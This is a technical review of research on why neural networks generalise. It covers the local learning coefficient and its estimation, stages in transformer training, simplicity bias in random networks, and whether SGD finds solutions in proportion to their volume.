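*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies polynomial networks, whose activation function is a power such as z², and considers functions that no smaller version of the architecture can produce. Here, a parameter setting is good if the only directions that preserve the function to first order come from the architecture's symmetries. If every real parameter setting for such a function is good, then m = 1 and λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of symmetry dimensions. If an interior setting is not good, λ is strictly lower.

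Even in the simplest example, λ differs between target functions. For the network ba²x², λ is ½ at every nonzero target and ¼ at the zero target, which can be represented without any units.

Symmetry alone lowers λ very little in a wide network with ordinary layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, subtracting half the number of rescaling directions from d/2 lowers it by less than 0.1 per cent. λ can be much smaller than d/2 only if there are redundant units, dependence among the network's gradients on the data, or directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic.

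### Estimating the local coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the volume law inside a small ball around one solution θ*. No point in the ball may have lower loss than θ*, and no point with equal loss may be more degenerate. The ball's size can matter, because the most degenerate minimum inside it sets the exponent, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. For the loss a²b⁴, a ball of radius ½ around (0, 1) gives λ = ½. A ball of radius 2 gives λ = ¼, because it also contains the more degenerate minima at b = 0.

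Measuring volumes directly is infeasible with millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They weight parameters by exp(−tL), where t sets how strongly the sampling concentrates on low loss. The total weight falls roughly as t^(−λ), so the average excess loss is about λ/t, and multiplying it by t gives an estimate of λ.

The usual choice is t = n/log n, following *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which proves that the average loss at this t has the same leading terms as the free energy. Lau and colleagues turned the idea into the following procedure:

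1. Start at the trained network θ* and record its loss.
2. Compute the gradient on a small random batch and change the parameters by −(η/2)(t∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)), where γ sets the strength of a pull back towards θ*.
3. Add Gaussian noise of variance η to every parameter. Steps 2 and 3 together are known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, discard the early ones and average the loss over the rest.
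5. Subtract the loss at θ* and multiply by t.

With 50,000 examples, t is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss gives an estimate of about 460. An error of 0.001 in the starting loss would shift the estimate by nearly 5.

The settings need careful tuning. The estimate diverges if η is too large and is too low if η is too small, because the chain does not travel far enough. A weak pull lets the chain escape to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative, while a strong one hides the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend waiting until the loss along the chain has stopped rising.

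They tested the method on randomly generated deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's exact values, even when SGD had found the solution. But they had developed their tuning advice largely on the same family of networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) compares the method's estimates with exact values for small polynomial networks with only two free parameters. SGLD underestimated λ in every case. With a squared activation function, the error was 9.7 per cent for one layer and 75.2 per cent for five.

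There is no general guarantee that the estimator is accurate. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), it probably has a bias that depends on the step size, and the existing convergence proofs make assumptions that the networks of interest do not usually satisfy.

### Noise, baselines and slow convergence

Cai's *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) shows that some errors remain even with perfect sampling. For the cross, λ is ½, but with the pull that Cai used, the average excess loss at t = 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.43. The gap comes from the multiplicity and shrinks logarithmically as t grows. By Cai's formula for a chain centred on the crossing, t would have to be about 10⁴¹ for the estimate to come within 0.01 of ½.

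The estimate is also harder to make in the middle of training, when the network is not at a minimum and there is no obvious baseline to subtract. On a slope with no curvature, the standard estimate is negative, and its size depends on the steepness of the slope and the strength of the pull. Imai's 2019 alternative needs no baseline because it uses t² times the variance of the loss along the chain. However, measuring the loss on random batches also adds variance. Cai estimates this extra variance by measuring the loss on several batches at the same parameter setting, then subtracts it.

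Cai applied five versions of the estimate to five small networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the averages.

| Version | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the network's current loss | −3,161.1 | 252.7 | 373.4 |
| Baseline: lowest loss along the chain | 235.0 | 116.8 | 90.9 |
| Baseline: lowest loss along the final network's chain | 4,322.5 | 502.8 | 90.9 |
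| Variance, uncorrected | 3,083.6 | 800.9 | 558.8 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385.0 | 179.8 | 228.1 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, two versions rise and three fall. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. Removing this noise revealed a low point between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks, followed by a rise of 28 to 39 per cent. Cai does not treat the corrected curve as a true LLC, because it still depends on the strength of the pull. The experiment covers only one kind of small network, but it shows that the estimation method can determine whether degeneracy appears to grow or shrink during training.

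### Stages in the training of transformers

The best-known use of the LLC is to divide training into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2025) estimated it at many points during the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each of its inputs contained pairs (x, y) generated by a new random linear rule, and it had to predict the next y.

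Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network's behaviour or internal structure within each stage. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and uses their positions |
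| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts about zero, whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |

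Each model also had a final stage in which no significant change was found. Repeating the training with five random seeds gave similar stages, with more variation late in the language model's training. In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

The evidence is correlational. Networks change in many ways during training, and searching for a change after fixing the boundaries makes a match easier to find. An earlier preprint had "drives" in its title, but the published version replaces it with "and" and calls the evidence suggestive.

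The estimates also don't closely meet the conditions the theory assumes. Most of the networks measured during training were not at minima, and the baseline was the current loss, the choice that gave negative values early in Cai's runs. For the language model, t was only about 22. The curves can still be useful for comparing different points in training, but their heights are not reliable estimates of λ.

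The LLC also fell during some stages, including the third stage of the language model and the two late stages of the regression model. In the switching example, the posterior instead moves to a solution with lower loss and a higher coefficient. A falling LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation of these falls as an open problem. Many weights in the regression model's final normalisation layer went to zero during its two late stages, which may account for part of the fall there.

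### What the coefficient leaves out

The volume law holds as ε approaches zero, and a real dataset may be far from that limit. The loss a² + 0.000001b² has λ = 1, because both directions are quadratic. But if a and b lie between −1 and 1, any ε well above 0.000001 allows b to take every value, and the volume shrinks in proportion to √ε, as if λ were ½. With 50,000 examples, 1/n is 0.00002, so the posterior behaves almost as if b were free. The recurrent networks described earlier had Hessian eigenvalues spread smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so in such networks the apparent coefficient can depend heavily on the amount of data. The volume that solutions occupy at realistic losses has to be measured separately.

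The results on free energy and generalisation apply to Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also influences which solutions SGD reaches, but have not proved it. In experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. As with sharpness, each of these settings could affect the LLC and test accuracy separately.

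Even for an ideal Bayesian learner, λ depends only on the expected loss under the training distribution. If that distribution contains only inputs with x₁ = x₂ for model B, all solutions on the line have the same expected loss, the same degeneracy and the same predictions on those inputs. A more degenerate solution also may not be more robust outside the training distribution. During the regression transformer's two late stages, the estimated LLC fell and predictions improved for typical inputs but got worse for unusually large ones.

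Nor is a low λ the same thing as a simple function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the truth, λ is ½, because the error near w = 1 is proportional to the distance from 1. If f₂ is the truth, the squared error near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ is only 1/16. This model makes the lookup table far easier to reach than the identity. Lau and colleagues therefore accept a criticism by Skalse (2023) that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. Such an explanation also has to show that the architecture gives simple functions the more degenerate parameters.

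## Why some functions take up more of parameter space than others

Researchers can measure, without any training, whether an architecture gives simple functions more of parameter space. They draw the parameters at random, usually from the distribution used to initialise networks, and record which function the network computes. The probability P(f) of drawing a function f is the share of parameter space that its neutral space fills, weighted by the sampling distribution. In Bayesian terms, a prior over parameters induces a prior over functions, which usually isn't uniform even if the prior over parameters is.

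### Counting the settings of a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, in which every input, weight and bias is +1 or −1. Each unit multiplies its two incoming values by its weights, adds its bias and outputs the sign of the sum, which is never zero because it adds three odd numbers. The network has nine parameters and so 2⁹ = 512 settings. There are four possible input pairs and so 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions. The settings are divided unequally among these functions, whereas an equal division would give each function 32.

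| Functions | Number of functions | Settings for each | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1; always −1 | 2 | 80 | 15.6% |
| +1 on exactly one or exactly three inputs (AND, OR and their variants) | 8 | 32 | 6.25% |
| +1 on exactly two inputs (x₁, x₂, XOR and their opposites) | 6 | 16 | 3.1% |

A unit with bias −1 outputs +1 only if both of its weighted inputs are +1, while a unit with bias +1 outputs +1 if at least one of them is. Each hidden unit therefore outputs +1 on either one or three of the four inputs.

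Now suppose the output unit has bias −1. The network outputs −1 everywhere as long as the two hidden units, after multiplication by their outgoing weights, are never both +1 on the same input. Of the 64 ordered pairs of hidden functions, 20 meet this condition. Because of sign flips, each pair arises from four settings, so 80 settings produce the constant output. XOR, which is +1 when the inputs differ, needs one particular pair in either order, so only 8 settings produce it, plus 8 more when the output bias is +1. The counts are unequal because many different pairs of hidden units produce a constant output and very few produce XOR. Sign flips don't cause the inequality, since they multiply every function's count by the same factor.

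The network is biased towards lopsided functions, which give the same answer to most inputs. This isn't quite a bias towards simplicity, because copying x₁ is simpler than XOR by most standards, yet both have 16 settings.

### Seven inputs

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis made the same kind of count for a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Ten billion random parameter settings produced some functions many times, whereas ten billion uniform draws from the set of functions would almost certainly never repeat one.

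The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), so the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89. If the law holds for all the functions, P(f) varies over some 39 orders of magnitude. The sample can cover only about eight of these, and the rest are extrapolated.

The frequent functions were all simple. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a bound that Dingle and others derived in 2018:

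P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The idea behind it is that a frequent function always has a short description. Anyone who knows the architecture can work out the probability of every function and assign short codewords to the likely ones. A function of probability P(f) then needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, plus a fixed number to describe the architecture. If P(f) is high, f can't be complex.

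This argument doesn't prove that a bias exists, because a map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions equal probability would also satisfy the bound. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that one exists for a single unit without a bias term, where random weights favour functions that give the same output on most inputs. Such functions have low complexity, because a function of n bits that outputs 1 on only T inputs needs fewer than 2nT logical operations. For deep ReLU networks, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that the function computed by a typical random network is insensitive to large changes in its input. The proof relies on an approximation that becomes exact only at infinite width.

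### What counts as simple

A function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is uncomputable. Valle-Pérez and colleagues therefore wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and measured how well a Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compressor could shorten it by finding repeated patterns. LZ complexity depends on the order of the inputs, and it misses regularities that aren't repetitions. For example, such a compressor can't distinguish the digits of π from random digits, although a short program generates them. Other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula, also correlated with probability, but the measures gave conflicting results for some functions.

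A low K(f) also doesn't guarantee a high probability, because the bound is only an upper limit. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* notes that some functions with highly compressible tables are unlikely. Parity, which indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is a natural candidate. It takes one line to describe, but its output changes whenever any single input bit flips.

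In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks with random weights compute on continuous inputs. They evaluated each network on a grid of points and used three measures: the function's average frequency as a sum of waves, its average order as a sum of polynomials, and its LZ complexity. The three measures agreed closely. Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights.

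With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, by contrast, complexity rose steeply with depth and with larger weights. Shortcut connections lowered it, and layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity, while width had no effect. The same changes had similar effects on an untrained GPT-2, whose text was repetitive by default and became more complex when tanh or sine replaced the usual activation.

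Whether a network is biased towards simplicity therefore depends on its design. Teney and colleagues built a network without this bias by making its parameters the coefficients of waves of every frequency. With random parameters, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless. Their complexity measures are also incomplete, because a single score doesn't capture the visible differences between the patterns that ReLU and tanh networks produce.

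### Weakening the bias

Simplicity and good performance could be correlated because some other property of networks causes both. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They did so by changing σ_w, the scale of the random initial weights, in ten-layer tanh networks with seven binary inputs. When σ_w is large, each layer moves nearby inputs further apart, and after ten layers similar inputs can have unrelated outputs.

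They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one uniformly at random does no better than chance. Networks with σ_w = 1 generalised well when the target was simple, while those with σ_w = 8 did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

The networks with σ_w = 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what they measured at σ_w = 1. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K) instead,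 the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so a level 100 bits higher is about a million times as likely. *A brief note on simplicity bias* makes the same point about bit strings, that a random draw may still be complex even if probability falls quickly with complexity.

Larger initial weights also affect how training proceeds, so this experiment doesn't isolate the prior completely. The network is also tiny. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called it "extremely unrealistic" and recommended rejection. Mingard and colleagues replied that enlarging the network changed nothing fundamental, and that they obtained very similar results in the limit of infinite width. They also found that increasing σ_w or depth worsened generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 and 5,000 training images. For these datasets, they could only estimate the prior over complexity,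 using a measure of how densely the boundaries between categories lie around the data.

### Learning by guess-and-check

The simplest way to turn a prior over functions into a learning method is guess-and-check, which draws parameters at random and tests them on the training data until a setting fits every example. It uses no gradient, so any ability to generalise must come from the prior and the data. With a uniform prior over a bounded region, the probability that a draw fits every example is proportional to the volume of the solution set, as *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) points out. The method is too slow to be practical beyond a few dozen examples, which limits experiments that compare it with SGD, but its generalisation can be analysed exactly.

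Let p be the probability that one draw computes the target function, and imagine making all the draws before seeing any data. The target turns up after about 1/p draws, and guess-and-check stops there at the latest, because the target fits every example. The method therefore chooses among roughly 1/p functions fixed in advance.

A function that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p functions is bad and still fits is at most about e^(−εn)/p. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

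n ≥ (log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The proof in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) needs a slightly larger second term, 3 log(2/δ), because the number of draws is itself random. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 1,600 examples guarantee an error below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, although finding a solution could take 10³⁰ draws. The time needed grows as 1/p, while the amount of data needed grows only as log(1/p). The formula for the amount of data doesn't include the number of parameters.

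It enters only through p, and redundant units help here. Suppose a small network, the teacher, computes the target, and we train a wider network whose weights each take one of Q values, including zero. The wide network copies the teacher if some of its units have the teacher's weights and all the others have outgoing weight zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any of the Q values.

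With 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, a teacher of 5 units, no biases and Q = 4, copying the teacher means fixing 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. Specifying each weight takes two bits, so p is at least 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. The bound then requires about 42,000 examples for the same error and confidence. If all 101,000 weights had to match, it would require 2.8 million.

In deeper networks, switching off a unit means setting all its outgoing weights to zero, which makes a copy of the teacher less likely. Giving each unit its own scale factor fixes this, because setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off. For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues have a theorem only for two-layer networks, and it requires the training inputs to lie some distance from the teacher's boundaries.

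Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proves a similar result for random trees of AND and OR gates. If a target function of n bits needs L gates, a random tree computes it with probability at least ¼(8n)^(−L). The chance that a random tree that fits s examples agrees with the target on no more than a fraction ½ + ε of all inputs is then at most of order (½ + ε)^s (8n)^L. For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels, Berchenko suggests that targets needing on the order of 350,000 gates would be learnable. That figure is too high for an accurate classifier, because the bound gives only about 12,000 gates at 90 per cent accuracy.

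Both results assume that a small description of the target exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would account for a 25 per cent error on ImageNet by ResNet50, a standard network, if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters labelled the images perfectly, but nobody knows whether such a teacher exists.

### When the favoured function is wrong

Suppose the tiny network is trained on three examples. The target is −1 when both inputs are −1, and +1 when exactly one of them is +1. Only OR and XOR fit, and they differ on the remaining input. OR has 32 settings and XOR has 16, so guess-and-check returns OR two times out of three. On the remaining input, this is better than tossing a coin if the target function is OR, but worse if it is XOR. Averaged over all 16 possible targets, no method does better than a coin toss on inputs outside the training examples.

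The solution set is the same whichever function is true, but the good solutions fill two-thirds of it in one case and one-third in the other. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object on these grounds to treating volume as a basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the target outside the training data, which the landscape doesn't determine. They attribute the large volume of good solutions, where it occurs, to simplicity bias. But whether simplicity bias helps generalisation also depends on the target. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that explanations of this kind must still show that a preference for simple functions is right for the data.

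A prior towards simple functions is wrong for some tasks. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, take the remainder after division by M, and report whether that remainder was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions when the researchers scaled up the input to each activation, which shifts the prior towards complex functions. Others failed at every scale, so matching the target's complexity isn't sufficient.

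The bias toward simple functions can also hurt when more than one feature predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes trained networks that relied entirely on the simplest predictive feature and ignored more complex ones, which causes errors if the simple feature stops being predictive.

The usual architectures suit so many real tasks partly because researchers selected them for doing so. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, shortcut connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers kept whatever worked on their data, much of which has simple structure. By contrast, training a network to reproduce a single image in fine detail requires activations very different from ReLU.

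## Does training land where the volume is?

Guess-and-check chooses among solutions in proportion to their volume by construction. Gradient descent starts at one random point and follows the slope, so it isn't guaranteed to do the same. According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent comes close enough that trained networks generalise mainly because the solutions that do well on new examples fill more of the low-loss region.

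### Three claims under one name

Researchers use the name for at least three claims:

1. Training samples from the posterior, so two settings with equal loss and equal prior density are equally likely.
2. Training picks regions in proportion to their volume. A run may end anywhere inside a low-loss region, as long as the chance of reaching the region matches its volume.
3. Most of the volume with zero training error generalises well. This describes the landscape and leaves open what training does in it.

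Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider the claim about the posterior probably false for real networks. They find the claim about regions more realistic, along with a looser variant of it. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)],

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's volume weighted by the initial distribution of parameters, and D is the average factor by which training has raised the density of runs there. The looser variant requires only that the volume term outweighs the density term. If A has a million times the volume of B, and training raises the density in B a thousand times more than in A, then A is still a thousand times as likely.

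Model B shows that training can select solutions in proportion to their volume and still generalise badly. The model computes ax₁ + bx₂ and has one training example, the input (1, 1) with target 1. The starting values of a and b come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent always changes a and b by equal amounts, so it keeps a − b at its starting value and stops on the line a + b = 1. If the same Gaussian is the prior, a − b has the same distribution under the posterior on that line, because a − b and a + b are independent. Training therefore samples from the posterior. But if the true rule is to copy x₁, only about 9 per cent of runs come within 0.1 of the right answer on the input (1, 0).

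Grokking suggests that training can miss the solutions with the most volume even when those solutions generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient training with cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. In grokking networks, gradient-based optimisers can get trapped in solutions that do not generalise.

Training can also reach regions in the proportions the posterior gives them without sampling from the posterior. For example, suppose many runs start in a valley with loss ½(a² + 4b²), with equal spread in a and b. With very small steps, a shrinks as e^(−t) and b as e^(−4t) over training time t. The runs are about 20 times as spread out in a as in b at t = 1, and about 400 times at t = 2. In a posterior with a broad prior, the ratio is always 2. Every run still ends in the same valley, so this mismatch doesn't affect which valley training reaches.

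The noise in SGD could in principle make training land where the volume is. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like a posterior sampler, at a temperature set by its noise, if the noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points. Scherlis and Belrose note that in practice the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Even Langevin dynamics, which deliberately adds uniform noise, would need unrealistically long runs to sample from the posterior.

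### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Mingard and colleagues tested the claim about the posterior at the level of functions, where differences inside a valley matter less. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped as soon as the network completed an epoch with no training errors. They then recorded the labels the network gave to 100 test images and treated this string of labels as its function. About 10³⁰ such strings are possible.

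They repeated the training a million times and counted how often each string appeared. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the Bayesian posterior using a Gaussian process, which is the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. They could condition the Gaussian process on the training data without training a network.

The two sets of frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of strings made up 90 per cent of the probability in both cases. The samples shared 913 strings, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. The average error on the test images was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a network that classified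 film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

This agreement is less surprising than the comparison with 10³⁰ possible strings suggests. Only 166,751 strings contain three errors or fewer, and any method with about 98 per cent accuracy will mostly produce one of those. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the error rates on individual images roughly determine the probability of each string. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore give broadly similar probabilities to the strings. That SGD and the posterior tend to misclassify the same images is still evidence of a shared bias, but of a less detailed match than the plots of individual functions suggest.

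The agreement also depended on the data. When the researchers randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, the average error was 13.4 per cent for the optimiser and 5.80 per cent for the posterior. Strings that both methods found still held 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the optimiser's. Mingard and colleagues expected something like this. They argue that the set of starting points from which training reaches a function should grow with the function's volume, but only when volumes differ by enough orders of magnitude to outweigh everything else. Wrong labels reduce these differences. The agreement improved, however, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

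They call the remaining differences between optimisers second-order effects. The differences are small compared with the gap between a trained network and random guessing, but not compared with the trained network's error rate. With cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14 per cent. The experiment also does not show how well the infinite-width approximation matches the posterior of a network of ordinary width.

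### Guess-and-check against SGD

Comparing optimisers is an easier way to look for a bias in the landscape. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two other methods. All thirteen versions generalised far better than a linear model, so the researchers attributed much of this generalisation to the geometry of the loss. However, all these methods improve a network step by step, and they might share a bias for that reason.

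Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. One of their methods was guess-and-check with uniformly random weights, and another was pattern search, which tries changes to the weights. On training sets small enough for these methods, they found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, and they concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

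Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the result to the starting weights. With each method, they generated 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started between −1 and 1, as in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, the SGD networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images and the guess-and-check networks 82.8 per cent. With the more usual Kaiming initialisation, which scales the starting weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

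Large starting weights produce large output scores. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its cross-entropy loss and gradient are close to zero, so SGD practically stops. Some images may still lie very close to the boundary between the two categories. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps going and moves the boundary further from the images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number doesn't change the labels the network assigns.

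The 13-point gap therefore comes partly from what SGD does after it reaches zero errors. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. Guess-and-check accepts any network that labels the training images correctly, however narrow its margins. Stopping SGD early did not remove the whole difference. After a single epoch, SGD's losses, corrected for output scale, were similar to those of guess-and-check, but SGD still had higher test accuracy at equal corrected loss.

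Researchers also disagreed about how to make that correction. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's scores by the product of the norms of its weight matrices, and at a fixed corrected loss, wider networks found by guess-and-check seemed to generalise better. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest rate at which the scores change with the input, which relates more directly to the distance from the boundary. With this correction, wider networks seemed to generalise worse. The average accuracy, which needs no correction, hardly changed with width for guess-and-check but rose for SGD. Width also didn't change the probability that a random network fits the training data, so the improvement must come from SGD. Adding depth improved neither method and often made them worse.

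All these networks learned from at most 32 examples in two categories, because guessing takes exponentially more compute as the number of examples grows. With so few examples, most networks in the zero-error volume generalise moderately well, and properly initialised SGD finds ones that generalise unusually well.

### Counting solutions without guessing

Random guessing rarely finds parameters that fit a larger training set, so measuring the volume of those solutions requires another method. Physicists face the same problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy, since those arrangements can be extremely rare. They call this count the density of states and its logarithm the entropy.

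*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied this idea to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among parameter settings with zero training error, the most common test accuracy by volume was very high, and it was higher still in deeper networks. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used techniques from molecular simulation to extend the method to four tasks. At low training loss, the solutions with the most volume generally matched or beat those found by SGD in test accuracy. The published version (2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one task, it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

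Guess-and-check and the physical simulations thus gave opposite answers. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set was responsible, and measured the volume at sizes in between. Their networks have only binary weights, +1 or −1, so volume becomes a number of settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. For a network with 75,958 weights, nobody can check all 2^75,958 settings, but the Wang–Landau algorithm estimates their relative numbers with a random walk:

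1. Start with the same guess for g at every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply g at the current pair by a factor f, initially 2.718, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root. Stop when f is almost 1.

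Without the rule in step 3, the walk would spend nearly all its time among the most numerous networks, which are useless. With the rule, it visits each pair at a rate proportional to the true count divided by the current g. When it visits all pairs equally often, g is therefore proportional to the true count. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks between them. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

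Among networks with zero training errors, the count peaks sharply at one test accuracy, and a network drawn at random from this set would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent on the whole training set. Accuracies are in per cent, the gap is in percentage points, and the columns give the number of training images.

| Data and network | Random: 30 | Random: 300 | Random: 600 | Gap: 30 | Gap: 300 | Gap: 600 |
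|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 66.6 | 75.0 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 68.7 | 77.1 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 | 62.1 | 67.3 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

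In five of the six rows, the gap shrinks at each step. In the deeper MNIST network, it falls from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rises to 12.6. Chance may explain the rise, since gradient descent's accuracy in this network varied by about 5 points between runs. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches instead, the gap again shrank overall, but it grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases.

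A shrinking gap in percentage points is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both methods are approaching 100 per cent accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, random solutions make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when there are 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when there are 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The two methods therefore move closer together by both measures on Fashion-MNIST, but only by the gap in points on MNIST.

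Training set size may not be the only reason the earlier studies disagreed. With 600 images, Pakman and colleagues still found gaps of 5 to 14 points in favour of gradient descent, but they did not test the larger training sets that they say Yang and colleagues used. The studies also define solutions differently. Guess-and-check and the binary count include every setting with no training errors. Yang and colleagues looked only at settings with low training loss, which excludes networks that barely get the training examples right. Since SGD gains much of its advantage by widening margins, this difference may matter as much as the amount of data.

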